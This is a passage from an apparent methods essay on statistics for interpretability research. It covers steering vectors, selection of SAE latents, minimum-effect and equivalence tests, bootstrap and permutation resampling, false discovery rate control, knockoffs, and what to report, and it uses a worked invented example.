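These explanations could all be true. Ablating language units chosen using only ten sentences and ten strings of non-words would show how much the number of examples matters. In Enkhbayar's study of Melville's style, ablating the neurons that best distinguished Melville's text from imitations often improved the style of the generated text, by the study's own measures.

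### Which behaviours steer well?

Steering experiments provide more encouraging evidence for effect sizes. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun and colleagues tested steering on 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-chat. For each behaviour, they computed the difference-in-means vector from 250 pairs of answers and added it to the activations at layer 13 while the model answered 500 other multiple-choice questions. They measured how much this increased the logit of the answer matching the behaviour, relative to the other answer.

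The steering vectors worked on average, but they pushed the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across behaviours. Behaviours with a higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer questions where the model was pushed the wrong way. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun reports statistically significant rank correlations between d′ and both measures, and with an overall ranking of the behaviours. With 36 behaviours, any correlation stronger than about 0.33 is significant at the 0.05 level, so a significant correlation does not show that d′ predicts steering precisely.

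The length of the steering vectors may explain part of this relationship. A steering vector is the average of many differences, one for each pair of answers, and it is shorter when those differences point in different directions and partly cancel. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the behaviours that steered best, and more than four times as long for those that steered worst. The individual differences also tended to be shorter for the behaviours that steered worst, so their steering vectors were less than half as long as the best ones. Most of the experiments added each vector at its original length, so the intervention was also smaller for behaviours with a low d′.

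Braun also used linear discriminant analysis to find directions that separate the two groups as well as possible, and projected the activations onto them. The groups no longer overlapped, even in an example of a behaviour that steered poorly. However, Braun fitted the direction to 1,000 activation vectors with 4,096 entries each and then plotted those same vectors, so fitting alone could have produced the separation. The plot therefore does not show that the model represents such behaviours clearly along a direction other than the steering direction.

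Braun notes that the link between d′ and steering is a correlation. Both may depend on whether the model represents the behaviour along one consistent direction. More than one steering vector can also work for the same behaviour. Vectors computed from different styles of prompt often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), but they steered about equally well on average and mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours.

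### Choosing a layer

Hundia and colleagues used d′ to choose which layer to steer. A full search covered 22 layers at five steering strengths each, or 110 runs for each combination of model and behaviour. They compared this with steering only at the layer with the highest d′, which takes 5 runs, and with trying the three layers with the highest d′, which takes 15. When they tried three layers, they kept the one that worked best on a separate set of validation questions.

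On multiple-choice questions, the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the full search's improvement, and the best of the top three layers achieved 97%. The median loss of accuracy relative to the full search was 0.04 for one layer and 0.02 for three. Each test set had only 50 questions, so these losses equal two questions and one question, respectively.

The method did worst on hallucination, the tendency to make things up. For this behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 0.36 without steering, 0.48 at the layer with the highest d′ and 0.66 at the best of three, while the full search reached 0.80. (Accuracy here means how often the model gives the answer that matches the behaviour.)

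A median of 97% is less impressive if three arbitrary layers would do almost as well. Neighbouring layers have similar activations because each one only adds to the residual stream, so several of them may work almost equally well. Still, the result shows that ranking layers by d′ can avoid most of the computation in a search.

The ranking also helped when the model wrote free text, which another language model scored. The earlier figures for this setting were for a single layer, and trying three made the choice depend much less on where the researchers had measured the activations. With three layers, the median was 100% for vectors built from the average over a response, 99% for the end of the prompt and 90% for the last token of the response. Trying three layers did not always make up for a poor ranking. When the researchers steered Llama towards a survival instinct with averaged activations,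 the best of three layers scored 0.50, compared with 0.76 for the full search.

### Predicting single outputs

Hundia and colleagues also tried using the same measurements to tell whether steering had worked on an individual output. They ran the finished text through the model again without steering and checked which side of the midpoint its activation fell on. In multiple choice, this worked very well for the three behaviours with a high d′ and hardly at all for the other two. In free text it was unreliable, with results that varied widely between behaviours, models and ways of building the vector, even though d′ was still useful for choosing layers.

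This is partly because choosing a layer requires only a rough ranking of averages, in which errors on individual texts tend to cancel, whereas judging one output requires that particular text's projection to fall on the correct side of the threshold. Free text also differs more from the examples used to build the vector. Hundia and colleagues created those examples by instructing the model either to show a behaviour or to do the opposite, so these represent two extremes. A steered response may fall in between or change partway through, which a single number for the whole response may not capture.

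Even a perfect result in this test would not have shown that the model uses the direction to produce the behaviour. The activations came from text the model had already written, so the test could only show whether the direction can detect the behaviour.

### Interpretable latents and useful latents

A similar gap appears when researchers judge SAE latents by how easy they are to interpret. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe each latent and predict which new texts would activate it. Like d, this score depends on when a latent is active and not on what its activation does, though it isn't an effect size. They then steered with the latents and had a language model rate whether the output expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction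 and read fluently.

SAEs with more interpretable latents were somewhat better for steering. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (τ = 0.54) and disappeared among those with many active latents.

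These figures compare whole SAEs, so they do not directly show how well the interpretability of one latent predicts its usefulness. Wang and colleagues also tested a way to select individual latents, by amplifying each one and measuring how much this changed the probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens. Steering with the latents that caused the largest changes improved the steering score by an average of 53% over the best previous selection method, which also used a latent's effect on the output. Once they had selected latents this way, the correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its steering score was about zero.

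### When separation is a useful guide

Separation has been most useful for comparing layers for the same behaviour. The researcher measures d′ along the same direction they later use for steering, and the steering vector keeps its raw length, which d′ discards. Because the layers belong to one model and are compared on the same texts, many confounds affect them all alike. Even so, d′ only produced a shortlist, and much of the improvement from 83% to 97% came from steering at three layers and checking which worked best.

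The contrast between sentences and non-words also identified units that the model depends on. A broad contrast like this is a reasonable way to find parts of a network that matter for ordinary text. It is much less reliable for narrow abilities, especially when the researcher has few examples and selects single units.

Researchers still need interventions because g, the sensitivity of the output to a feature, depends on the later layers, so they cannot find it by collecting or analysing activations at one layer more carefully. Ablation and steering also test different things. If steering along a direction changes the output but ablating it does not, the direction can influence the behaviour, but the model may normally rely on something else or have a duplicate. If ablation impairs the behaviour but steering has no useful effect, the feature may be something the model needs for many tasks.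 The evidence that a feature has a specific role is strongest when ablation impairs the behaviour and little else, and steering produces the behaviour in text where it would not otherwise appear.

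## How should a comparison be designed, tested and reported?

Suppose a researcher wants to find SAE latents that are more active on reasoning text than on other text. The SAE has 16,384 latents, and each condition has 1,000 documents of 200 tokens each. The intraclass correlation ρ is 0.05 for every latent. The researcher holds out another 500 documents per condition for a final measurement.

### Choosing what to test against

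The usual analysis tests whether each latent's d differs from zero, with a Bonferroni correction for 16,384 tests. If the researcher treats all 200,000 tokens per condition as independent, the standard error of d is √(2/200,000), or 0.0032, and a latent passes if its d is at least 4.67 times that.

Clustering gives a design effect of 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95, which reduces the effective sample size to about 18,300 per condition and raises the standard error to 0.0105. The table compares these two tests with a third, which tests whether d exceeds 0.5.

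| Test | Standard error of d | Smallest d that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Is d different from 0? (tokens treated as independent) | 0.0032 | 0.015 |
| Is d different from 0? (allowing for clustering) | 0.0105 | 0.049 |
| Is d greater than 0.5? (allowing for clustering) | 0.0106 | 0.55 |

The error in the first row is serious because about 16% of the latents (roughly 2,600) would pass even if none truly differed between the conditions. The second test is valid, but a d of 0.05 is trivial for almost any purpose.

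The third is a minimum-effect test. The researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter, here 0.5, and makes the null hypothesis "d is 0.5 or less". The test statistic is approximately

z = (observed d − 0.5) / standard error

With a one-sided Bonferroni correction, z must be at least 4.52, so the observed d must be at least 0.5 + 4.52 × 0.0106 ≈ 0.55. A larger sample would lower this threshold toward 0.5 but never below it.

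Testing against zero and then keeping the latents whose estimated d is above 0.5 does not ensure that their true values are above 0.5. A latent with a true d of 0.49 would pass both steps about 17% of the time. Geneticists have the same problem when they look for genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples. The paper on *edgeR v4*, a software package for this task, warns that combining separate cut-offs for p-values and effect sizes can fail to control the false discovery rate. The package offers a minimum-effect test instead.

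In a comparison of breast tumours with normal tissue in *Topconfects* (Harrison, Pattison and colleagues, 2019), 13,784 of 17,932 genes differed significantly from zero, too many for a biologist to follow up. The paper's method repeats the minimum-effect test at many thresholds and ranks each gene by the largest threshold it passes, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one threshold in advance. In the invented study, a latent with an observed d of 0.80 would pass any threshold up to about 0.75.

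Harrison and colleagues rank genes by the raw change in activity, because Cohen's d puts every gene on a different scale. They accept d for choosing biomarkers, where the signal has to stand out from the noise. The same requirement applies to a monitor that reads a latent.

### How should the researcher choose the minimum?

The minimum d depends on what the latent is for, and *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, advises researchers to choose and justify it before seeing the data. Averaging over tokens increases d, so a minimum of 0.5 is a much weaker requirement for document averages than for tokens. For example, an observed d of about 0.71 between document averages would meet this minimum, but it corresponds to a d of only 0.16 between tokens.

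A minimum on d also excludes rare latents. To pass, an on-or-off latent that is never active in one condition would have to be active on more than 11% of tokens in the other, and most SAE latents are active far less often. To study rare latents, a researcher could apply the same kind of test to a different quantity, such as the difference in the share of documents that activate the latent.

### Showing that a difference is negligible

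Researchers sometimes want to show that a latent does not distinguish two conditions, for example that it responds equally to a text and its paraphrase. A non-significant result does not show this, because a small study can miss a large difference. Researchers can instead use an equivalence test, where the null hypothesis is that the true d lies outside a chosen range, such as −0.1 to 0.1. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against each end of the range. Both reject at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the range.

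Suppose a latent has an observed d of 0.01. In the invented study, its 90% interval runs from −0.007 to 0.027, so the difference is negligible by this standard. With only 20 documents per condition, the interval would run from −0.11 to 0.13, and the researcher could not tell whether the difference was negligible. An ordinary test against zero would give a non-significant result in both cases.

A latent can also be both significant and negligible. For example, a latent with an observed d of 0.06 would pass the Bonferroni-corrected test against zero, and its 90% interval of 0.043 to 0.077 would lie within the margin.

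*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) ablates SAE latents that may signal grammatical errors, and one of its criteria is that the ablation should leave grammatical sentences unaffected. The effect on those sentences must be within a small tolerance and must not differ significantly from the effect of ablating random latents. The tolerance is sound, but the second condition becomes easier to meet with fewer sentences. A confidence interval that fits inside the tolerance would be better evidence.

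Researchers must also set the margin before seeing the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead calculates the smallest margin that each result would support. For one effect, estimated at −0.088 standard deviations, that margin was 0.174. The paper calls these margins exclusion bounds, which rule out larger effects, and does not present them as proof of equivalence.

To claim that two distributions match, a researcher has to compare more than their means, and even a proper equivalence test on d compares only means. Suppose that in one condition a latent equals 10 on 5% of the tokens and 0 on the rest, while in the other it equals 0.5 on every token. Both means are 0.5, so d is zero, even though a single value is enough to identify which condition it came from.

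### Resampling documents

The calculations so far used a known ρ. For real latents ρ is unknown, but the cluster bootstrap avoids having to estimate it. The researcher draws 1,000 documents at random with replacement from each condition, keeps all the tokens in each drawn document, and computes d from them. After repeating this a few thousand times, the researcher uses the standard deviation of the d values to estimate the standard error, and the middle 95% of the values as a 95% confidence interval.

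For a latent with a d of 0.60, the interval would be about 0.58 to 0.62. Resampling individual tokens would give 0.594 to 0.606, which is much too narrow.

The bootstrap works badly for very rare latents. If only three of the 1,000 reasoning documents activate a latent, about 5% of the resamples will contain none of them. If no document in a condition activates it, no resample will contain one that does, and the interval will not reflect the possibility that new documents might activate it.

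A permutation test uses the documents differently, to find out what the search would produce if the labels meant nothing. The researcher pools all 2,000 documents, randomly relabels half of them "reasoning", and computes d for every latent. After 999 shuffles, the p-value for one latent is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a d at least as large) / 1,000

This p-value can never be below 0.001, and reaching the Bonferroni threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁶ would take more than 327,000 shuffles. A solution that needs fewer shuffles, like the one Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used, is to record the largest absolute d across all latents in each shuffle and require each latent's actual absolute d to exceed 95% of these maxima. If the latents were independent, the resulting threshold would be close to the 0.049 in the table. It would be lower if many latents rose and fell together, because there would be fewer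 independent chances of a large value. Shuffling tokens instead of documents would again give the false threshold of 0.015.

If the documents come in matched pairs, the researcher should swap labels only within pairs. The permutation test cannot directly test whether d exceeds 0.5, because shuffling the labels creates data in which the conditions do not differ. To test that, the researcher can put the bootstrap standard error into the formula for z.

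### Controlling the false discovery rate

Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive, which is strict for a search that may produce hundreds of candidates. The alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected latents. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this in four steps:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
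2. Compare the k-th smallest with k × q / m, where q is the target rate.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its cut-off.
4. Select the latents with the k smallest p-values.

Here is an example with five latents and a q of 0.05.

| Rank k | p-value | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 |

The largest k whose p-value meets its cut-off is 3, so the procedure selects the first three latents, even though the second latent's p-value is above its cut-off. Bonferroni correction would select only the first.

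In the invented study, the p-values should come from the minimum-effect test, so that a "false discovery" means a latent whose true d is 0.5 or less. If the procedure selects 400 latents, the p-value cut-off for the 400th is 400 × 0.05 / 16,384 = 0.0012. This corresponds to an observed d of about 0.53, compared with 0.55 for Bonferroni. With this much data, the choice of minimum d affects which latents are selected far more than the choice of correction does.

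The procedure's guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related. SAE latents may violate this condition. In feature absorption, for instance, a general latent fails to activate when a more specific one does, which pushes their values in opposite directions. The more conservative Benjamini–Yekutieli correction works under any dependence. It divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, about 10.3 here, which would raise the required d for 400 discoveries only from 0.53 to 0.54.

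### Knockoffs

All these tests consider one latent at a time. Model-X knockoffs control the false discovery rate while considering the latents together. The method gives every latent a synthetic copy that has no connection to the labels, then checks whether the real latent is more useful than its copy. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018) describe the copies as negative controls in *Robust inference with knockoffs*.

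The researcher must generate the copies without looking at the labels, and swapping any latent with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all the latents and copies unchanged. Shuffling a latent's values meets the first condition but not the second, because it breaks the latent's correlations with other latents. If latent A carries information about sentiment and latent B merely correlates with A, B will seem related to sentiment but its shuffled copy will not. The comparison will then favor B, even though B adds no information about sentiment beyond what A carries. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014), which introduced the method, warns that shuffled copies can control the false discovery rate extremely poorly.

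If the latents follow a normal distribution, there is a simple recipe. For a single latent x with mean 0 and variance 1, it is

copy = (1 − s) · x + √(2s − s²) · noise

where the noise is standard normal and s is between 0 and 1. The copy also has variance 1, and its correlation with x is 1 − s. The version for many latents uses their covariance matrix, so that each copy also keeps the right correlations with the other latents.

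Enkhbayar applied this to SAE latents in November 2025, in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. From an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on the small model Pythia-70M, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation, because estimating the covariance matrix requires more sentences than latents. A logistic regression then predicted sentiment from the 512 latents and their 512 copies, with a penalty that pushed most weights towards zero. Each latent's score was

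W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its copy|

An irrelevant latent is as likely to have a negative W as a positive one. The number of latents with W below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant latents have W above t, and the method chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed, which means at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower.

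If the assumptions hold, the expected share of false discoveries is at most 10%. This is an average over repetitions of the study, so more than 10% of these particular 129 could be false, contrary to what the paper suggests. The other 75% of the latents may still carry signal. Some may have missed the threshold for lack of data, and others may be redundant. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016), which developed the model-X version, counts a variable as irrelevant if it adds nothing to what the others provide, so two identical sentiment latents would both be irrelevant.

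The paper also reports a Cohen's d of 1.79 between the scores of selected and rejected latents as evidence that the two groups really differ. But the same score, W, determined the groups. Splitting any normally distributed set of numbers into its top quarter and the rest would give a d of about 2.7 by the same formula.

### Do Gaussian copies work for sparse latents?

The guarantee requires independent observations and a known distribution for the latents. Enkhbayar generated the copies as if the latents were normally distributed. He acknowledges this approximation in the abstract, but says in the list of contributions that the method does not assume normality. SAE latents are far from normal. One of the top ten discoveries was active on only 5% of sentences, whereas a normally distributed copy is almost never exactly zero.

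Simulations in *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) give some reason to worry about the normal recipe. It failed to keep the false discovery rate at its 10% target on sparse data, where 30 randomly chosen variables in each observation shared one value and the rest were zero. It also failed on data with many extreme values. Copies generated by a neural network met the target in both cases.

By contrast, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, proved that the recipe works for non-normal data as the sample grows, provided that W depends only on means and covariances. They also tested it on HIV mutations, which are either present or absent, and the false discovery rate stayed close to its target in almost all cases. These results are compatible with the failed simulations, which had only 200 observations. But the weights in a logistic regression depend on more than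 means and covariances, so the proof does not cover Enkhbayar's analysis.

Barber and colleagues bounded how far the false discovery rate can exceed its target, based on how badly the researcher has estimated each variable's distribution given the others. The bound is a worst case, and the actual excess may be much smaller. Researchers can check this directly by keeping the real latent values, generating artificial labels from a known subset of the latents, and counting the false discoveries. *Deep Knockoffs* did this with HIV mutations and found that the normal recipe allowed slightly too many false discoveries. No one has yet done the same with SAE latents, so we don't know how close the actual rate is to the 10% target.

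### What no correction can fix

Suppose the reasoning documents in the invented study contain numbered steps and the others do not. A latent for numbered lists could then have a d of 2. It would pass the minimum-effect test and survive any correction for multiple testing, because its average does differ between the conditions. Knockoffs would not remove it either if it helped to predict the label. The researcher has to prevent this confound when choosing the texts, by varying reasoning and numbered steps independently.

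*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* states that its results show association, not causation. With knockoffs, a latent that detects the word "terrible" would be a correct discovery in a sentiment dataset, although the paper presents the method as a way to separate real computational patterns from spurious correlations.

### Intervals for interventions

Ablation results need intervals too, and researchers often report them as a single average. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a remedy for any score between 0 and 1. The researcher first states which inputs and which interventions the average is supposed to cover. If the number of runs n is fixed in advance, a 95% interval extends on either side of the average by at most

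√( ln(2/0.05) / (2n) )

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often setting one latent to zero changes the model's answer to a reasoning problem. Estimating that rate with an interval of ±0.05 requires 738 independent problems. If the researcher tests ten latents and wants all ten intervals to hold together, each interval requires about 1,200 problems.

This formula fails if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, 100 looks at the data raised the false-positive rate of a 5% test to 37.6%. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid at every sample size at once, so the researcher can stop at any time. For groups of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, the simplest kind gave an interval of ±0.07 after 2,000 runs, while a kind that uses the low variance of the scores gave ±0.005.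 Asiaee also shows how to sample suspected failures more often without biasing the average, by giving less weight to cases sampled more often than the stated distribution requires.

The choice of interventions can matter more than the width of the interval. In another experiment, Asiaee removed half the units in one layer of a small image classifier and swapped some of the remaining activations between images. The reduced network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each activation had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee notes that an interval can be valid even if the chosen score does not capture the mechanism of interest.

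### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs to interpret a comparison, with invented entries for one latent from the study. The latent has a value of 5 when active, and it is active on 35% of reasoning tokens and 11% of other tokens.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Documents, 1,000 per condition for the search and 500 for the final measurement |
| Pooling | None, with 200 tokens per document |
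| Version of d | Pooled standard deviation, unpaired, between tokens |
| Raw difference | 1.2 (averages of 1.75 and 0.55) |
| Held-out value | d = 0.59 |
| Interval | 0.57 to 0.62 (95%, cluster bootstrap on the held-out documents) |
| AUC | 0.62 |
| Number of features searched | 16,384, of which 400 passed a test for d above 0.5 at a 5% false discovery rate |
| Baseline | Largest d after shuffling document labels: 0.05 in 95% of shuffles or less |
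| Intervention | Setting the latent to zero changed 4% of answers on 738 new problems (95% interval 0% to 9%), compared with 3% for a random latent |
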